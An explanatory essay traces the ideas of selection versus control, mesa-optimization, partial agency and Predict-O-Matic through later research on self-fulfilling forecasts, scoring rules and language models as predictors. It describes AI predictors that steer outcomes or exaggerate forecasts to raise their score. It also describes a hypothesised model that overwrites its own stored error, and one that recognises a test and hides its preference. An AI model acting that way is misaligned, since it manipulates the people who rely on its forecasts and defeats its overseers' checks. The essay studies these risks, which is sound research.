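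In *What does Optimization Mean, Again?* (2019), Manheim placed gradient descent between selection and control. It moves through the space of options step by step, as a controller would, but people nearly always use it for selection. Gradient descent is also hard to score on Yudkowsky's measure. With ten parameters and a hundred possible values for each, a full grid has $100^{10} = 10^{20}$ points, or about 66 bits. Gradient descent might find the same minimum in roughly a hundred steps if there are no other local minima. A commenter on the series raised this kind of comparison and wasn't sure how many bits gradient descent should get. Demski still thought the measure basically made sense, but not the underlying picture of optimisation as random search.

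Manheim argued that selection and control tend to fail differently. Selection is especially prone to picking extreme candidates that score well on the measure but badly on the real goal. Control is more prone to failures in which an action breaks the connection between the measure and the goal, because a controller can't start again. For example, someone trying to get as much water as possible into a cup might break the cup by pushing it against a wall to catch more.

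Demski first replied that Goodhart's law should perhaps apply almost exclusively to selection. A selector has an explicit measure that one can compare with the real goal, whereas a controller's goal is often just an observer's interpretation. He soon backed away from this and said the law's application to controllers was more complex.

Manheim also claimed that mesa-optimizers are always control systems, produced by a selection process. This is compatible with Hubinger and colleagues' definition if the mesa-optimizer resembles a chess program, although the two sound like opposites. Manheim used the distinction and also changed it, and he said he was writing partly to clear up his own confusion.

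A commenter, John Maxwell, doubted that such abstract categories were very useful, since a particular technique may not have the flaws its category suggests. Demski agreed that they were very limited and said that people should mainly use them to raise concerns, not to argue that a system is safe. Maxwell replied that a concern can be too vague to be useful. If someone objected that a biotechnology plan wasn't "robust against adversarial examples", a term from machine learning, the planners wouldn't know what to investigate.

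### Flint, Byrnes and learned learning

Alex Flint took a different approach in *The ground of optimization* (2020). He defined an "optimizing system" as one that tends to move from a broad range of starting states to a much smaller set of target states, even if something disturbs it on the way. One of his examples is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly adjusting an estimate $x$ to reduce $(x^2-2)^2$. If someone overwrites the estimate while the program is running, the next steps bring it back. A tree also qualifies, because it keeps growing after losing a branch. A bottle cap that keeps water in a bottle is not an optimizing system, because water that escapes has no tendency to return.

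Flint's definition covers both selection, as in the square-root program, and control, as in the tree. He says Demski and Garrabrant's embedded agency strongly inspired his work, but his essay does not link to *Selection vs Control*. LessWrong's topic page lists the essay under that heading, but this is poor evidence that he used the distinction.

One LessWrong reviewer combined the two approaches. The reviewer always pointed to Demski's post when discussing optimisation, but preferred to distinguish internal optimisation (search) from external optimisation (Flint's systems). On this view, every internal optimiser is also an external one. Another reader objected that a search based on a false model of the world may find plans that are excellent in the model but achieve nothing outside it. The reviewer replied that the search at least pushes the computer's own memory toward a target state.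 The claim then holds, but only if the computer's memory counts as the thing being optimised.

Steven Byrnes borrowed the vocabulary in *Mesa-Optimizers vs "Steered Optimizers"* (2020), where he notes that by "optimizer" he means a "selection"-type optimizer, one that plans by searching over possible actions. He distinguishes two ways people might build one. They could search over algorithms until they found one that optimises, or write a learning and planning algorithm themselves and steer it with rewards as it ran. Byrnes thinks the human brain works roughly in this second way. He compares inner alignment failure to a person who avoids an addictive drug because taking it would give them a goal they don't want. The steering resembles control in Demski's sense, since it corrects a single run as it happens, but Byrnes doesn't make that connection.

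In August 2020, Demski applied his distinction to evidence about trained models. Researchers had described reinforcement-learning agents that kept improving after their weights stopped changing, so they seemed to have learned how to learn. Some people on LessWrong took this as a sign of mesa-optimization. Demski agreed with a reader that the results didn't show search, and he separated "mesa-search" from "mesa-control". He didn't find mesa-control very reassuring, because a learned learning algorithm could still adapt to new situations and behave in clever new ways.

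He also warned that a good predictor can look like a learner. For example, a model that knows from training that long rainy spells tend to continue will forecast rain better after several rainy days, simply by applying that pattern. Another commenter made a similar point about the agents, which had tried the options in bandit problems and then stuck with the best one. The commenter found this no more surprising than a Pong program looking at the ball. Demski had first called the results significant evidence that mesa-optimization was common in existing systems. He later called them only a small amount of evidence, although thinking about the issue still made him expect inner alignment problems more than before.

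One commenter questioned whether the new distinction between mesa-search and mesa-control "actually mean[s] much". The comment appeared under *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning algorithms* (2020), the post that had started the debate.

### Maps, civilisation and careers

*Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* (2021) builds a new distinction on Demski's comparison with maps. Someone looking for a particular rock in a pile can search a map, by weighing every rock and searching a spreadsheet of the results, or search the territory, by comparing the rocks directly on a balance. Errors in the first method can come from the measurements, the spreadsheet or picking up the wrong rock at the end, while the second relies only on the balance. The post calls Demski's distinction between selection and control similar, but the two distinctions don't always match. For example, Demski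 considers evolution to be selection, but it tries out real organisms and has no map.

One reader saw an advantage in the new version, because a controller can contain a selector but a search in the territory can't consist of a search in a map. The same reader complained that the post still didn't explain what "search" means. Manheim commented that the post was a better-written version of what he had tried to say in 2019, but he thought it overlooked the resources each trial uses.

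The evidence for some other uses is much weaker. In Yudkowsky's 2021 dialogue with the AI researcher Richard Ngo and the 2022 post *Searching for Search*, the only evidence is a link to *Selection vs Control*.

*Control vs Selection* (2024) applies the terms "selection" and "control" to civilisation, which its author suspects changes mostly by control. Building a house by control means starting work and changing the house along the way, while building it by selection means comparing several blueprints first. The author describes selection as often happening in the mind, which is closer to searching a map than to Demski's original definition, and wasn't sure that others would understand the terms this way.

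Ngo made fuller use of the distinction in *On Goal-Models* (2026). He suggests that intelligent agents may have detailed models of how they want the world to be, instead of a function that scores every possible outcome. An agent close to its goal can then steer toward it, as a missile does, or as a chief executive does when keeping a company on course. A high-school student who wants to become a chief executive is too far from that goal to steer toward it, and first has to select a plan. A dancer uses control while performing but has to select which piece to learn.

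Ngo then asks where people's selection criteria come from, and suggests that people are controlling their identities. Someone who thinks "I'm a good person" keeps choosing plans that fit that description. The outermost process may therefore be control rather than selection.

A commenter argued that the student and the dancer are both using control in Demski's sense, because the student gets only one career and the dancer has to predict which piece will go well. For a clearer case of selection, the dancer could learn half a dozen dances, perform them all for a coach and keep the one the coach liked best. The commenter is right that the student can't try several careers and keep the best. But if the student imagines several plans and compares them before committing to one, that is a selection process inside a control process, as in the chess program.

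## Theorems and experiments: partial agency, myopia and Predict-O-Matic

In *Partial Agency*, Demski argued that ordinary supervised learning, which trains a network on questions with known answers, doesn't quite favour every behaviour that lowers the network's total error. One might expect it to, because training a neural network is a selection process.

Suppose that a network's answer to one question can influence the next question. A bad first answer adds 0.1 to the error on the first question but makes the second so easy that its error falls by 0.5, which lowers the total by 0.4. However, training adjusts the network one question at a time. After the first question, it weakens the patterns in the network that produced the bad answer. After the second, it strengthens the patterns that produced the easy answer, whether or not they helped make the question easy. Demski compares these patterns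 to parasites because they benefit from the manipulation without being weakened for it. The same patterns might happen to produce both answers, but they would share the reward with all the others that could answer the easy question, so their gain might not make up for their loss.

This is partial agency, because training optimises through one channel of influence (the quality of each answer) and ignores another (the effect of an answer on later questions). A stop-gradient does the same thing deliberately, by blocking the learning signal from passing through a chosen path. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, takes into account the rewards that follow an action over time, so it can learn to accept a lower reward now for a higher one later.

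Demski had tended to assume that agents would use every channel available to them, and that attempts to prevent this would fail. Supervised learning made him less sure, because it restricts which channels a system uses without anyone having to add a penalty. He also thought this restriction was desirable, because a predictor should change its beliefs to fit the world rather than the reverse. His argument was informal, and he asked whether anyone could formalise it.

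One commenter thought that evolutionary algorithms, which keep the best models in a population, would favour manipulation, but later withdrew the argument because a model that makes the next question easier also makes it easier for its rivals. Another commenter traced the effect to the assumption that training examples are independent. Demski at first agreed, but then noticed that Solomonoff induction, an idealised predictor that weighs all computable hypotheses, doesn't make that assumption and still gives no credit for manipulation. A hypothesis gains weight by predicting well, whether or not it helped make the prediction easier.

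Wei Dai, a longtime LessWrong contributor, raised a harder problem. Demski's argument covers influence on later questions, but a model might also tamper with the scoring of the current one. Training could produce a mesa-optimizer whose goal is a low number in the memory location that stores its error. It would answer questions well until it had learned enough about the computer to output a string that exploited a flaw and overwrote the number.

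Hubinger replied that he would be very surprised by this. He expected mesa-optimizers to have goals that are simple to state in terms of their inputs, much as evolution gave people an aversion to pain rather than a desire to spread their DNA. The counterargument was that a model with a simple goal would score worse than one whose goal involved the stored number, so enough training on varied data might eventually produce the second kind. Demski agreed with Dai that myopia alone doesn't guarantee that a system will only fit its beliefs to the world.

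### Forecasts that change the outcome

Myopia also does not solve the problem in Demski's Predict-O-Matic parable. The system learns to forecast accurately, and people act on its forecasts, so a forecast can score well by causing the event it describes.

Demski made the gap explicit in a follow-up post that described a goal by weights $w_n(i)$, which give how much decision number $n$ values reward number $i$. Under "absolute" myopia, the weight is 1 when $i=n$ and 0 otherwise. A predictor with this goal won't spoil one answer to make the next easier. But if several forecasts would each come true once announced, it can still choose the one that scores best, because the reward is for that same decision.

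Hubinger wanted a stricter objective, one that depends on the output but not on its effects. Demski liked the idea but worried that one could rewrite any goal about the world as a goal about outputs, by scoring each output according to its expected results.

A predictor can also drift into self-fulfilling forecasts without looking for them. One reader of the parable offered a small model with two possible outcomes, A and B. If the machine predicts A, then A happens 99% of the time. If it predicts B, then B always happens. The machine doesn't know that it has any influence. It estimates how often each outcome occurs and draws its predictions at random in those proportions. If it predicts B a fraction $\phi$ of the time, B happens with frequency

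$$\phi + 0.01\,(1-\phi),$$

which is higher than $\phi$ unless $\phi$ is already 1. Its estimate therefore keeps rising until it always predicts B. Demski gave a more everyday case, in which someone often asks the machine what they will do and then tends to do it. Their behaviour becomes more regular, the forecasts improve, and neither the person nor the machine was trying to bring this about.

The discussion also raised the opposite danger, that a predictor might make the world *less* predictable. A prediction market pays traders for improving on the current forecast, so a trader who can secretly cause a surprise can profit from it. If parts of a predictor compete in a similar way, they may have the same incentive.

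### Maxwell's dualist predictor

John Maxwell thought the machine might not make self-fulfilling forecasts by default, because a learning algorithm treats data about itself like any other data. He called such a predictor "dualist" because its model of the world may contain a machine called Predict-O-Matic without giving that machine any special status. If it tried to predict its own next forecast, it would have to simulate itself simulating itself, and so on. It would then either get stuck or fall back on a rough model of the machine's usual forecasts. Maxwell offered \$100 for a clear account of how this could go wrong.

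Hubinger doubted that the separation would last. A dualist model stores information about its own reasoning twice, once in the part that makes predictions and once in its picture of the world. Training tends to favour simpler models, so he expected it to merge the two copies. Maxwell answered that a system can be good at predicting its own outputs without recognising them as its own.

Another objection was that models that find self-fulfilling answers may do better if engineers let the machine forecast the future and then score it on what happens. This can't happen when the machine trains on a fixed set of past events, because its forecasts can't affect the outcomes it learns from. Maxwell accepted that the problem could arise but considered such training closer to reinforcement learning than to the design he had in mind. This narrows his claim a good deal, since engineers might train a machine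 this way while believing they were doing ordinary supervised learning.

In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* (2019), Maxwell himself described further problems. A dualist predictor may have learned that Predict-O-Matic's forecasts always come true. If it then imagines a future in which the machine forecasts X and something else happens, it will reject that future as implausible and revise it until the forecast and the outcome agree. If operators keep asking the same question and the machine learns of its previous answer each time, its answers may also settle on one that comes true. Two machines without self-awareness could likewise reach self-fulfilling forecasts by reacting to each other's.

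Maxwell suggested asking what would happen if people ignored the forecast and took no action. If the answer was bad, they could ask what would happen if they took a particular action. Later papers found difficulties with both kinds of question.

### The most rewarding forecast

The forum debate was mostly about whether a predictor would find a self-fulfilling forecast. In *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, Treutlein, Hudson and Oesterheld (2022) asked whether it would have an incentive to report one. A fixed point is a forecast that equals the true probability once people have heard it. A scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecaster who can't influence the outcome gets the best expected score only by reporting their real belief.

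One such rule is the quadratic score, $1-(p-y)^2$, where $p$ is the forecast and $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose that the fixed point is 70% and that each extra percentage point in the forecast raises the true probability by 0.3 points. The probability after the forecast is then

$$f(p) = 0.7 + 0.3\,(p-0.7) = 0.49 + 0.3p,$$

and the expected score works out as

$$0.51 + 0.68p - 0.4p^2.$$

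This is highest when $0.68 - 0.8p = 0$, so the best forecast is 85%.

| Forecast | True probability after the forecast | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 0.790 |
| 85% | 74.5% | 0.799 |
| 100% | 79% | 0.790 |

The forecaster exaggerates because the score rewards predictability as well as accuracy. Raising the event's actual probability from 70% to 74.5% makes the event easier to predict, which adds about 0.020 to the expected score, while the forecast's error of 10.5 percentage points lowers it by only about 0.011. Even a forecast of complete certainty has the same expected score as the honest forecast.

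In 2023 the work became a conference paper by Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. "Performative" is the standard term for predictions that influence what they predict. The paper proves that, under fairly mild conditions on how forecasts influence events, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, unless it is at an extreme such as 0% or 100%. The reason is easiest to see with two outcomes. Let $G(p)$ be the expected score of a forecast $p$ that is exactly right, and let $g$ be the slope of $G$. At the best forecast, a small change gains nothing, which means that

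$$g'(p)\,(f(p)-p) + f'(p)\,g(p) = 0.$$

If the forecast is honest, $f(p)=p$ and the first term disappears. The second term must then be zero too, so either the forecast has no influence at that point or $G$ is flat there. For the quadratic score, $G$ is flat only at 50%, so an honest forecast is optimal only by coincidence.

The size of the error depends on the scoring rule. With the example's slope of 0.3, the best forecast under the logarithmic score, which corresponds to the usual training loss for language models, is about 79%, while the true probability is about 73%. For two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues show that an exponential scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. But such a rule makes accuracy far more important at some probabilities than at others, and they prove that any rule with a small enough error does the same. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule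 can make the error arbitrarily small.

In their simulations, errors above 5 to 10% were common. For the largest set, they generated 1,000 random ways for a forecast to influence five outcomes and got results for 948 of them. On average, the forecast was 0.100 away from the true probabilities and 0.152 away from the fixed point. These are toy models in which influence is always linear, so the figures are weak evidence of how far a real system would exaggerate.

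Demski's influence is visible in the 2022 forum version, which GreaterWrong lists among the posts that link to *Partial Agency*, but not in the published one. The main conference paper has no work by Demski in its reference list and states that, to its authors' knowledge, no earlier work addresses whether AI oracles, systems that only answer questions, have an incentive to report fixed points at all. Readers of the parable had argued about a closely related question in 2019, although none had proved a theorem about scoring rules.

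### Why stop-gradients restore honesty

*Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* (2023), by Treutlein and Hudson, cites Demski and a 2018 paper by Foerster and colleagues for the idea of a stop-gradient.

In the example, the forecaster chose 85% because it accounted for the forecast's effect on the probability. A stop-gradient removes that consideration by treating the current probability as fixed. After a forecast of 85%, the true probability is 74.5%. With that number held fixed, a strictly proper rule makes 74.5% the best forecast. Announcing 74.5% changes the probability to 71.35%, announcing 71.35% changes it to about 70.4%, and the forecasts settle at 70%. The process can stop only at a fixed point, where the forecast equals the probability.

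Ordinary training can have this effect without anyone intending it. If training adjusts a network's forecast toward the outcome that followed, the calculation treats that outcome as fixed. Treutlein and Hudson show that this update is, on average, the same as one with an explicit stop-gradient. Their result is close to a formal version of Demski's argument about supervised learning, though in their setting a single forecast influences its own outcome, while in his one answer influenced the next question.

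Other training methods lack this protection. Reinforcement learning that rewards a forecast for its eventual score leads back to 85%. Treutlein and Hudson also cite a 2020 paper by David Krueger and colleagues for a less obvious example. If engineers try many learning algorithms and keep the one with the lowest total error over a whole run, each algorithm gets full credit for making its own later questions easier. This removes the free-rider problem that protected Demski's supervised learner.

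Honest forecasts can still be harmful. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. In their model, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all prove accurate. Under the quadratic score, the 10% and 90% forecasts both score 0.91 and the 60% forecast scores 0.76, so maximising the score gives a reason to avoid 60% but no reason to choose 10% over 90%. With a stop-gradient, the result depends on the starting forecast. Repeated forecasts that start at 50% drift down to 10%, and those that start at 65% drift up to 90%. In the second case, a bank run becomes likely even though nothing is steering toward it.

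### Competing forecasters and sets of answers

Maxwell's proposal to ask about particular actions has another incentive problem. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson 2025) describes a person choosing between two actions who wants a certain outcome. The first action has a 50% chance of producing it and the second a 25% chance. If the forecaster is scored logarithmically and answers honestly, the person takes the first action and the expected score is −0.69. If the forecaster says the first action has a 20% chance, the person takes the second, and the expected score rises to −0.56 because the second action's result is easier to predict.

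Hudson's solution is to use at least two forecasters and reward each one with its own score minus the average score of the others. A forecaster then gains nothing by steering the person toward a predictable action, because doing so helps everyone's score equally. The person also has to believe the most favourable forecast for each action. If one forecaster gives the first action 20% and a second honestly gives it 50%, the person takes the first action. On average, the honest forecaster then gains about 0.22 and the liar loses the same amount.

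By the main theorem, the person takes the best action in every equilibrium under these rules, and the forecasts for that action are honest. Another theorem shows that among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules of this kind can provide the incentive. The proofs assume that every forecaster knows the true probabilities, and forecasters that share a mistake would have no reason to correct it.

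Hudson tested the idea in a simulated environment with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. Without the zero-sum rule, the models learned to steer the choice toward predictable actions. Their accuracy across all actions rose, then fell sharply, and the simulated person's benefit levelled off. With the rule, both kept improving. Zero-sum training also removed manipulation that models had already learned. The version that compared two slightly different predictions from one model removed it faster and more thoroughly than simply removing the incentive to manipulate. The experiment used no language models or real-world data.

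The paper cites nothing by Demski. Hudson dates concern about oracles influencing outcomes to a 2017 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke, two years before the parable. In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) traces the general problem through economists and philosophers back to 1928, and notes that two 1954 papers proved that self-consistent public predictions exist.

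Heitzig also rejects Maxwell's other question, about what would happen if people ignored the answer. People who ask the oracle a question intend to read its answer, so the forecast would describe a situation they aren't in. Heitzig would let the oracle influence people but have it report a set of probabilities, so that it can't choose among self-fulfilling answers. The set must contain exactly the probabilities that could result if people adopted the whole set, or any part of it, and acted on that. If several sets qualify, the oracle reports the smallest.

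One can build the set from the bottom up, starting with the probability if the oracle gives no answer, then adding the probability that would result from announcing that number, and continuing until nothing new appears. In the example with a fixed point of 70%, suppose that the probability is 60% when nobody hears a forecast. Under a mild assumption about how people react to ranges, the oracle would report the interval from 60% to 70%. The smallest set can miss self-fulfilling forecasts far from the starting point, so Heitzig also gives a version that includes them all. Both versions assume that the oracle already has an honest estimate of how people would react to each possible answer, and producing that estimate is much of what the training would have to achieve.

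### Language models as predictors

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) applies these ideas most directly to language models. It proposes treating a language model as a predictor of what text would appear under given conditions. For example, a user might describe a researcher starting a project and ask for the report a year later. The paper's safety argument assumes that the model is myopic and, like Demski's supervised learner, doesn't choose early outputs to make later ones easier to predict.

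Demski is among more than twenty people thanked in the acknowledgements for conversations and comments, but he is not in the reference list. On myopia, the paper refers readers to Hubinger's later writing and also lists *Open Problems with Myopia* (2021), by Mark Xu and Hubinger. Hubinger had mentored two co-authors, Treutlein and Hudson, in their work on fixed points. Demski's ideas could easily have spread through the acknowledged conversations, although Hubinger had been working on myopia before Demski wrote about it.

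The paper also cites *Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, for the claim that people can direct a predictor toward many different ends. A simulator is a model that can imitate many different writers or characters without sharing their goals. Hubinger and Jermyn's group think a capable model must represent much of the world around a writer, since what people write depends on their surroundings. The model may then have to predict the effects of its own text. In a forum discussion of GPT models, one participant used Predict-O-Matic to make this point about stock prices. If traders read a model's forecasts, the model might account for their effects by simulating ever rougher versions of itself, or by searching for a forecast that would come true.

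An appendix to *Conditioning Predictive Models* proposes a test for this. The experimenter tells a model that people will try to do whatever it says, then asks which experiment they will run next and what the result will be. The experimenter then repeats the question but says that people will ignore the answer. If the model favours simple experiments only when told that people will follow its answer, it may be choosing futures that are easy to predict. The test looks only at behaviour, so it couldn't catch a model that recognised the test and hid its preference.
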